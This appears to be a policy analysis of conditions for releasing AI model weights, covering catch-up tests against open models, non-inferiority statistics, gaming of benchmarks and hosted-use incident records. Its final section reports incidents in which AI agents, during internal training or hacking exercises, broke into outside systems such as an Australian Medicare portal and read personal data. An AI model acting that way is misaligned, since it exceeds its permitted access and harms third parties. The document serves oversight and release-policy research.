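It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept the clause, so the 2025 wording needs checking before it is cited as current policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company's models were approaching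 or crossing thresholds that partly dated from 2023. On 18 November OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and external release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Meta's 2025 framework used a different test, which was whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic harm. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on whether other models have caught up. If two companies each hold a model that could enable the same harm, neither model does so uniquely, and on a literal reading both could pass. It would be safer to specify which alternatives count and who must be able to use them. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published no assessment of its most advanced open models against the framework, which did not commit it to do so, and outsiders therefore had little chance to see how Meta applied the test. The wording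 may be out of date, because Zhang, writing in June 2026, cites a newer Meta document for the company's thresholds.

In January 2025, the US government wrote a catch-up condition into an export rule on model weights. The rule tied its control of closed models to the strongest open model. The government reasoned that there is little point in stopping a company from exporting a model no stronger than one anyone abroad can download. The condition depended on an outside event rather than the exporter's opinion of its own product, so a foreign laboratory could loosen American controls by publishing a strong enough model. The government later rescinded the rule, which is now useful only as an example of drafting.

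None of these texts settles all the premises. A fuller definition, with illustrative numbers, might be:

> Open models have caught up with version 2.0 when a model that anyone can download matches it on every dangerous ability listed in the annex. The developer fixes the annex on the day hosted access begins. The comparison assumes that the actors named in the annex have modified both models as far as they can. Those actors must be able to obtain the hardware the matching model needs, and version 2.0 must not be substantially cheaper for them to run. The matching model must have been public for 60 days, and neither the developer nor anyone it funds may have published it. The developer must also test whether the two models together can do what neither can do alone.

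The ban on the developer's own models stops it from opening a slightly weaker model first and then citing that as the match. Fixing the annex early limits a reluctant developer, which could otherwise keep adding obscure abilities that no open model has. Outsiders could check part of the comparison by downloading and adapting the rival model. They can't adapt version 2.0 while its weights are private, so they need the developer's cooperation for the rest.

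### Small steps that add up

Critics could raise a ratchet objection to even a careful definition. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can accumulate without any single release breaking the rule, as they could in GPT-2's staged release. Wallace and colleagues warn that, under their own method, successive open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any clear jump. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

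A rule that required an exact match in every respect could not cause this, because opening a model no better than the best open one doesn't raise the best open score. Real rules allow some shortfall. If an open model can score three points lower and still count as a match, each opening can raise the best open score by three points, and ten openings can raise it by thirty. OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss was that it not be a significant advance, which is looser than requiring a match. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. If five later models each beat the best open model at the time by that much, the best open score would rise by 15 to 25 points in total.

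Abilities outside the annex can also rise, because nobody compares them. Other companies can raise the baseline without following any rule, so the least careful developer sets the level that others are allowed to match. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open.

A developer can fairly answer that refusing to publish would not lower the baseline, but every later developer can say the same, and the harm can add up. In the invented example, the developer's release adds 1 unit of harm to an existing 14, which it cannot remove. After six such releases the harm is 20 units, twice what it would be without open models, although each release added only one.

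The objection shows that a rule which measures only the latest step can't detect whether the total has become too large. It doesn't prove that the total will be unacceptable, because defences may improve between releases and the benefits of openness also accumulate.

### An absolute limit, a frozen baseline and periodic review

One reply is to set a limit that applies no matter how many rivals have passed it. OpenAI used such a limit in its first question about gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues do the same with their red lines. They recommend lower limits for open models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can supervise its use. They also base the level on how well society can withstand the harm, so a limit could rise after hospitals had improved their defences, but not because a competitor had released a model.

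An absolute limit is hard to defend once somebody else has opened a model above it. Keeping a second such model closed may protect few people, and it deprives defenders of a tool. The developer can still ask whether its own model is cheaper to run than the open one or would add something in combination with it. If neither is true, the main reason to keep the limit is that abandoning it would invite the next developer to go further. Krueger's point that tests cannot prove safety also applies to such a limit. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

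A frozen baseline compares every new model with the open models available on one fixed date. Suppose the best of those open models scored 40% on a test of a dangerous ability and the rule allows a total rise of 10 points. Three releases that each add 3 points would bring the score to 49%, and a fourth would reach 52% and fail. With a baseline that moved after each release, all four would pass.

The drawback is that a frozen baseline goes out of date. If other companies have since released open models that score 60%, blocking a model that scores 52% because of an old comparison achieves very little. The frozen figure works better as a trigger for review than as a ban. It shows how far open models have advanced since someone last judged the overall level acceptable, and when a model exceeds it, the developer can be required to make that judgement again before releasing any more weights.

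Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. To become a rule, this advice needs a maximum interval between reviews and a consequence for leaving one unfinished. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so reviews should probably be less than a year apart. Each review should cover every important open release since the last one, including competitors' releases, and compare the total rise in capabilities with the progress of defences over the same period. Until the review is finished, the developer should not open another model on the ground that others have caught up. Otherwise, the review will only record increases that have already become permanent.

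## Measuring whether open models have caught up

A catch-up rule depends on whether open models have matched one particular withheld model. Most published figures estimate how many months open models in general trail the best closed ones. These estimates can help a developer decide when a test is worth running, but they can't replace a test of the model it is withholding.

### The procedure

1. Name the dangerous capabilities, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Each one gets its own verdict.
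2. Choose the tests for each capability.
3. Choose the open models to compare, from those that the actors of concern could obtain and run.
4. Decide how to elicit both sides equally. Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability in a test, by prompting, tools or further training.
5. Set the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall at which an open model still counts as matching the withheld one.
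6. Run the tests and work out how far behind the open model could plausibly be, as well as how far behind it appears to be.
7. Repeat the comparison when a stronger open model comes out.

The developer should put the first five in writing before anyone sees a score, because it could otherwise use any of them to choose the result.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why each capability should be assessed separately. When its hosted version launched in October, it outscored OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a general index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But Moonshot had left cybersecurity data out of the model's training, so that score was poor evidence of its hacking ability.

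### A gap in score and a gap in time

A gap in score is the number of points between two models today. A gap in time is how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured both on 3 December 2026. It used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the index keeps a common scale over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points.

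| Open model | Score | Points behind | Days behind when the weights came out | Days behind on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 31 | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 45 | 175 | 177 |

At Kimi's ratio of days to points, Ergo's 45 points would equal about 135 days, but the measured gap is 177 days. The difference arises because the best closed score rises in steps, one for each record-breaking release, and the gap is always counted from one of those releases. Kimi's gap is counted from Claude Fable 5.1 and Ergo's from Claude Fable 5, which came out 84 days earlier. An open model that scores just above one of these records instead of just below it can therefore shorten its measured gap by months with hardly any improvement.

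A gap measured in time also grows when no model changes. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and still led on 3 December. Kimi stayed 31 points behind it throughout, while its gap in time grew from 69 to 93 days.

Averaging test scores doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026 it found that open models were behind by an average of 8 points and four months. Epoch compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Part of the mismatch between four months and eight and a half comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up.

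The size of a point can also change between editions. In its earlier edition, Epoch AI found a gap of about 7 points and compared it to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 edition, the same two models are only 2.7 points apart, presumably because Epoch recalculated the scale with newer results. Any rule that sets a margin in index points therefore has to specify the edition.

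The lag in months and the gap in points can diverge most just after a closed model makes a large advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but 9 points below Claude Fable 5, which had come out that month. The lag in months alone would have made open models look close.

A gap in score can also show what the stronger model is able to do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students and test tasks like exam questions. It estimates an ability θ (theta) for each model and a difficulty δ (delta) for each task, and the chance of success is then

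**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of completing a task. In spring 2026, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of completing, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. The formula gives each model a single ability score, which can't show that a model is strong in mathematics but weak at hacking. CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity, and a catch-up rule should likewise use a separate scale for each capability it covers.

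All these time gaps measure past progress. Kimi's 93 days are the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's level, so a developer that withholds a model as strong as Fable 5.2 can't add 93 days to the model's launch date to predict when open models will catch up. AISI makes a similar reservation about its own estimate for cybersecurity. Open models had kept up with the gains that closed models made until February 2026, but that doesn't show whether they will match the larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

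### How the current estimates were made

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, it repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the index, counting the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This gave a lag of four months. The lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, so two months of it depend only on how "caught up" is defined.

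Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of how long a task each model can complete, and found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. By the formula used earlier for calendar delays, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla promotes open software and calls its calculation simplified, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

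AISI's range of four to seven months covers only cybersecurity and comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A model can also get stuck in a long attack because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of its plan.

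CAISI tested models in five fields, weighted equally, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched overall the performance of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but on cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

| Source | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo | One general index, on 3 December 2026 |
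| Epoch AI | Four months, or six by the stricter definition | Many benchmarks, averaged over January to May 2026 |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed |
| AISI | Four to seven months | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated networks |
| CAISI | Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including unpublished tests |
| CAISI | Six months for GLM-5.2 overall, four on cybersecurity | Similar tests, with a separate cybersecurity scale |

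The estimates differ partly because they use different open models, but they also differ for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose and five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On one of AISI's simulated networks, it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not led the field. CAISI's estimate was eight months, and a developer could cite whichever of these four results suited it.

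Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary similarly. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, partly because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also thought the lag had shortened but that "the months are denser now", meaning that closed models gain more in each. The gap can also differ outside language and code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

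### A forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) plotted open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin then repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis offered. The average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On the company's coding index the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other measures it had grown moderately. He concluded that, depending on the measure chosen, parity could come at Christmas or not in the foreseeable future.

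On the forecast day, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. This is an imperfect check on its own, because his Progress Index is not the index Dborin had extrapolated. But the next day EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi also trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had used, so the straight-line forecast failed on that index too. The flat average was a better guide, although Raschka's 93 days is well short of five months.

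In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, and that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead. Others work out what it did and close the gap, until a new method starts the next era. A line fitted to the period when the gap is closing always reaches zero eventually, but the next jump may come first.

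Cloutier and colleagues also found that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model. But closed laboratories keep improving their models after the first one in an era, so the gap between open models and the latest closed model does not necessarily halve.

In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A developer could reasonably use that estimate to decide when to reserve staff for a test, but should not release a model's weights on the basis of a trend line alone.

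### A non-inferiority test, worked through

The statistical method for a catch-up test comes from medicine, where researchers often need to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated amount. Suppose the withheld model completes 60% of 400 hacking tasks, the best open model completes 58% of a different 400, and the margin is five points. The open model appears to be two points behind, which is within the margin. But another 400 tasks would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how different:

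**SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks per model. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The tester subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed difference to get a one-sided 95% lower bound of −2.0 − 5.7 = −7.7 points. The open model could plausibly be 7.7 points worse, which is more than the five points the rule allows, so the test has not shown that open models have caught up.

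The test also hasn't shown that open models still fall short. The corresponding upper bound is +3.7, so the open model might be better. The test shows catch-up if the lower bound is above −5 and a shortfall if the upper bound is below −5. A rule needs a separate "undecided" verdict for any other result, and the sensible response is then to run more tasks.

With these scores, the observed difference is three points inside the margin, so the open model passes only if 1.645 standard errors is at most three points. That takes about 1,450 tasks per model. Even then, if the true gap is two points, the open model passes only about half the time, because chance will often make the observed gap a little wider. For an 80% chance of passing, each model would need about 3,300 tasks.

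Giving both models the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. Some tasks are easy for both models or too hard for both, so only those on which exactly one model succeeds help to tell them apart. If d is the share of such tasks and g is the gap between the models' scores, the standard error of the gap becomes √((d − g²)/n) with n tasks.

| Share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds | Lower bound with 400 shared tasks | Shared tasks needed |
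|---|---|---|
| 48% (successes are unrelated) | −7.7 points | 1,450 |
| 30% | −6.5 points | 900 |
| 20% | −5.7 points | 600 |
| 10% | −4.6 points | 300 |

At 10%, the 400 tasks that were too few before are now enough, although neither score has changed.

Pairing also measures what someone could gain by having both models. Suppose that, of 400 shared tasks, both models complete 196, only the withheld one completes 44 and only the open one completes 36. The scores are again 60% and 58%. Releasing the withheld model could let someone who already has the open one complete up to 44 more tasks, raising their share from 58% to as much as 69%.

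Many real tests are much smaller than this example. ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks, has 41 tasks. AISI's 70 short tasks include only eight at expert level. If two models each solved half of 41 tasks, and one model's success on a task was unrelated to the other's, the lower bound on the difference in their scores would be −18 points despite the tie. If the models took the same tasks and their results differed on only 10% of them, the lower bound would be −8 points, still outside a five-point margin. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each task but don't make the set of tasks more varied.

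A small test can still show a large gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how often each model achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

The burden of proof matters as much as the number of tasks. A committee could instead declare that open models have caught up unless the withheld model is significantly better. Epoch's four-month figure rests on this kind of standard, which is reasonable for describing a trend. In a release rule, however, it would let a developer eager to publish get the verdict it wanted by testing very little, since with 40 tasks per model even scores of 60% and 45% do not differ significantly. In a non-inferiority test, whoever claims that open models have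 caught up must prove it, and having too few tasks makes that harder.

Setting the margin requires a judgement, which statistics can't supply, about how much weaker a model could be and still serve a particular attacker. Any generosity in the margin can add up over successive releases. A single margin on an average score is also not enough. The Decoder gives ExploitBench scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. These scores include credit for partial progress, so two models could be within five points of each other even if only one ever completes an attack. A rule can set a second, narrower margin for the most serious result.

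### Tests that hide a difference

CAISI published a standard error with each of its scores, so the same calculation can be done for real models. The table compares the open GLM-5.2 with the closed Claude Opus 4.8, using a five-point margin and assuming independent errors.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Lower bound on the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | −0.6 | Caught up |
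| PUMaC 2024, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.3 | −4.7 | Caught up |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | −4.2 | Caught up |
| FrontierScience, harder science | 74.5 | 79.5 | −12.0 | Undecided |
| CTF-Archive Diamond, hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | −16.0 | Undecided |
| PortBench, programming | 41.7 | 60.7 | −28.9 | Behind |
| ExploitBench, building attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | −19.0 | Behind |

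The tests on which GLM-5.2 has caught up are saturated, meaning that good models already get nearly everything right, so two models of different ability can tie. A developer that wanted to open a model like Opus 4.8 could report parity by picking only the first three rows, even though its model was far better at building attacks. The rule can exclude any test on which the withheld model scores above, say, 80%. It should also exclude tests that are too hard, because two models that fail everything tie.

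A test can also mislead because the open model's developer has prepared for it. Companies can train towards published benchmarks, deliberately or by letting similar questions into the training data. That may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much better on the tests its developer chose than on CAISI's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Epoch warns that its figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

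This error causes models to be opened too early. The developer of the withheld model can benefit from it without cheating by choosing a famous public benchmark, because competitors already seek high scores on such benchmarks to market their own models.

Unpublished tasks are the obvious defence, but they are hard to keep secret. CAISI ran the open models on its own servers, so their developers saw none of its questions. It tested the closed models through their providers' online services, so those companies received the questions. A developer that kept them could use them to prepare its next model, making the gap between open and closed models look wider than it is. Using fresh tasks for each round, never before sent to any provider, would avoid both problems at some expense.

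CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. Otherwise, even an honest tester could drop a test that gave an odd result and keep one that looked right.

### Giving both models the same chance

A developer that wants to publish its weights can make open models look better by comparison if it tests its own model poorly. If, in the worked example, it leaves out a useful prompt and the withheld model scores 56% instead of 60%, the open model, still at 58%, appears two points ahead. With 400 separate tasks per model, the lower bound rises from −7.7 to −3.8, and the open model passes. A developer that prefers to keep its model closed can make open models look worse by running them carelessly.

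Four points is a small drop, and a change in test set-up that nobody intended as cheating can use up most of a five-point margin. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. The same model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment with AISI, presumably because the set-up differed.

Evaluators can check their setup by first reproducing known results, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had installed GLM-5.2 correctly. A committee can likewise check the withheld model's scores by comparing those submitted under the rule with those in the developer's advertising. If the advertised score is higher, the developer should have to explain why, or the committee should use the advertised score.

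Safeguards can also distort the comparison, because a refusal looks like a failure. CAISI used versions of the closed models without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, but it kept the refusals trained into both the open and closed models. Its results therefore compare the models roughly as released. A catch-up test should also include versions of both models without these refusals. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

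Comparing models at equal effort requires choosing a measure of effort. CAISI gave each model the same token limit on a given test. Testers often do this because it is simple, but attackers' budgets are in money. At the developers' prices, one long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

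Repeated attempts can make up for a lower success rate. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On average, Kimi reached step 17 and the strongest models reached step 28.5. If Kimi's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten tries would produce at least one success about 65% of the time, roughly the same as one try with either of the two best closed models. One success is weak evidence of the true rate, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice nine failures. Still, a rule that compares single attempts could underestimate how useful an open model is to an attacker who has time and can fail unnoticed. The annex should set a monetary budget for each kind of actor and report both the result of one attempt and the best result within that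 budget.

### Which open models to compare

Actors with less hardware have weaker open models to choose from. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best available models at several levels of hardware. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. If the annex names people with one graphics processor as the actors of concern, the test has to use the best model that fits on that processor, not Kimi K3.1 Pro.

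A model's compressed version is often the right one to test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in compressed form because Z.ai appeared to serve that form to its customers, and it checked that the compression had not noticeably reduced performance. Heavier compression that lets a large model run on modest hardware could reduce performance considerably.

The ban on counting a developer's own open models would matter most to a company like Meta, which has both closed models, such as Muse Wonder, and open ones. According to Lambert, Meta's Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model by some distance in October 2026 but weaker than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The ban would therefore not have changed the result of a rule that considered all open models, but without it, a rule limited to American models would have compared Meta's closed models with Muse Spark Open.

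Open models that other companies trained partly on a withheld model's answers, a practice known as distillation, are a harder case. Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude explains part of Kimi K3's ability. Such a model should count, because an attacker can use it whatever its origin. But a developer that wanted to meet the release condition early could then be lax about stopping competitors from distilling its hosted model. The rule can require the developer to show that it tried to stop them.

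### Repeating the test

New open models arrive often. Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo all came out within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Few developers could run thousands of tasks on each new model. Developers could instead use a short public test to find the models that come close, and run the full procedure only on those. Because companies tune their models to public tests, the short test will let through too many models rather than too few, and the unpublished tasks can then reject the extra ones.

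Each repetition is also another chance to pass by luck. If an open model's true shortfall is exactly at the margin, a one-sided 95% test will wrongly pass it 5% of the time. If a developer tests eight such models, each on new tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about 34%. Requiring a second pass on another set of tasks lowers that chance to about 2%. The second test takes a few weeks and some money, which is a small burden given that nobody can undo a release.

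## A clean record in hosted use

Under a hosted-record trigger, a developer releases a model's weights after enough hosted use without a disqualifying incident. OpenAI reasoned similarly in its comment to the NTIA, writing that seeing no significant misuse of GPT-2 gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. But a developer may also see no misuse because it had no way to detect it. The rule therefore has to specify how thoroughly and for how long the developer must monitor for misuse.

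### Which events disqualify a model

The definition should cover both misuse by people and harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as a model breaking into an outside system while researching a question. If it relies on words like "serious" or "material", the developer can decide each case already knowing how the answer will affect the release. A rule based on facts is safer. It could count any case in which someone used the model to enter a computer system without the owner's permission, or in which named specialists judge that the model's answers gave real help towards a weapon.

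Attempts that the safeguards stopped need to be counted separately. When a filter stops a user from building ransomware, the safeguard has worked, but the attempt is still a warning for a decision about open weights, because the same person could have carried on with a downloaded copy. The state-linked hackers whom OpenAI cut off showed that capable groups wanted to use its models for attacks. If filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts, 3 successful attempts per million sessions imply about 300 attempts per million. Filters also block innocent requests, so someone has to check a sample of the blocked requests before treating the total as a measure of abuse.

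Other incidents concern only the hosted service. A leak of customers' stored conversations is serious, but it would not recur on the computers of people who had downloaded the model. A rule could sort events like this:

| Event | Effect on eligibility |
|---|---|
| Failure of the hosted service alone, such as leaked customer data | None |
| Attempt that a filter or a reviewer stopped | Enters a separate count, which has its own limit |
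| Successful misuse or harmful action with limited damage | Enters the main count |
| Successful misuse or harmful action that caused a harm the annex lists as severe | Ends eligibility under this rule |

The annex should define severe harm by its size, for example by the number of people affected or how long a hospital went without its systems. Otherwise, the developer can choose the category after the event and will rarely choose the last row.

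### Counting relevant use instead of days

Elapsed time is a poor measure of what a developer has learned, so the rule should instead count sessions in which the incident of concern could have happened. If 2% of a million sessions involve computer security, the developer has 20,000 sessions of evidence about hacking. The rule should also define a session. A model that answers one question has much less opportunity to do damage than an agent that works unsupervised for a day, so for agents it makes more sense to count hours of work.

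The kinds of user matter too, because employees of fifty vetted companies have little reason to commit fraud and a lot to lose. A rule can set a minimum amount of use for each group, including accounts that anyone can open and customers who build agents through the API. A record is worth more if it includes a lot of use of hosted models that customers have trained further, since this comes closest to what people do with open weights, although the provider can still watch it.

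The developer should also log which safeguards were running in each session. Even a million sessions behind strict filters would mostly test the filters, not the model. Sessions in which vetted users had fewer restrictions reveal more about the model, but those users are unusually trustworthy. The developer should report the two kinds of session separately, because a combined total would hide the weaknesses of both. It should also leave out sessions with older versions of the model, since it is not going to publish those versions.

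### What zero incidents prove

Suppose that every session has the same chance p of an incident and that sessions are independent of one another. The chance of no incident in n sessions is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only one time in twenty:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

After a million clean sessions, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to an upper bound of 3 per million.

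The calculation assumes that the developer notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only a share d of them, the chance of a *recorded* incident in a session is p × d, and the bound becomes

**p ≈ 3/(n × d)**

If a model's record shows no incidents in a million hosted sessions, and monitoring catches one incident in ten, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million. At 100 million sessions a month, that would be 3,000 incidents.

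The formula also gives the number of clean sessions a rule must require to establish a given bound. A bound of one incident per million sessions requires 3 million clean sessions if monitoring detects every incident, and 30 million if it detects a tenth of them. A bound of one per billion requires at least 3 billion. Hosted use can therefore provide some evidence about frequent abuse, such as fraud, but almost none about a catastrophe that would occur once in a billion sessions. A rule should not accept a low incident rate as evidence that severe incidents are impossible.

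The developer can measure d by having testers stage incidents through ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. If monitoring catches 30 of 100 staged incidents, the best estimate of d is 0.30, but that could be too high by chance, and a 95% lower bound is about 0.22. Using 0.22 raises the bound for a million clean sessions from 10 to about 14 per million. Even 0.22 may be too high, because real criminals adapt to monitoring and will probably be harder to catch than the testers.

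### Where the calculation breaks down

Sessions from the same customer are not independent. Suppose that a thousand customers have a thousand sessions each, and that each customer either abuses the model constantly or never does. The developer has a million sessions but only a thousand customers, so the upper bound should be 3 abusers per thousand customers. One new customer could then cause hundreds of incidents. A rule can account for this by calculating the bound per customer as well as per session.

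Releasing the weights also changes who uses the model. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and may have their card details, and that reason disappears once they can download the model. The first months of any record will also leave out criminals who need time to learn a new tool.

Finally, the safeguards change, because the provider's filters don't come with the download. If the filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts, as in the example, removing them could raise the number of successes a hundredfold even if the same people kept making the same requests.

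Each of these errors makes the risk of opening the weights look smaller than it is. The figure 3/(n × d) is therefore a bound on incidents only under hosted conditions. The bound for open weights could be much higher, and the hosted record alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

### Restarting the count after an incident

Many safety records start again from zero after an accident. On a busy service, this is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that the true rate is 3 incidents per million sessions and the rule asks for a million clean sessions in a row. A single attempt succeeds only 5% of the time. But if the count restarts after every incident, a clean run will arrive sooner or later by luck, and the average number of sessions needed is

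**(e^(pn) − 1)/p ≈ 6.4 million**

A service with 100 million sessions a month would reach that threshold in about two days. The developer could then truthfully report a million sessions without an incident, without having changed anything.

It is better to keep every incident in the total and require more use to make up for it. The 3 in the formula applies to a record with no incidents, and the corresponding numbers for one, two and three are about 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8. To keep the upper bound at 3 per million, the developer needs this much use:

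| Recorded incidents | Sessions needed if monitoring catches everything | Sessions needed if it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 21 million |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 26 million |

One minor incident then costs the developer some time without ending its chances, which also gives it less reason to hide the incident.

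Restarting the count makes sense only when the developer has repaired the weights it intends to publish, because the earlier sessions then involved a different model. A better filter on the hosted service doesn't justify a restart, since it leaves the weights unchanged. The rule should also limit the number of restarts. Otherwise, a developer could retrain the model slightly after every incident until it got a clean record by luck.

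### How long incidents stay undiscovered

A record can look clean because nobody has found the incidents yet. Several cases from 2026 give an idea of how long discovery can take. All of them arose in internal training or tests, where the models ran without the full safeguards of public products, so they are not evidence of how often hosted models cause harm.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September OpenAI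 emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

Anthropic's cases took longer to find. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, the earliest in April. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth breach, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read someone's personal information, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

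| Incident | Developer found it | Delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 24 September |
| Anthropic, earliest of three breaches, April | 24 July | About three to four months | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth breach, January | August | Six to eight months | 9 September |

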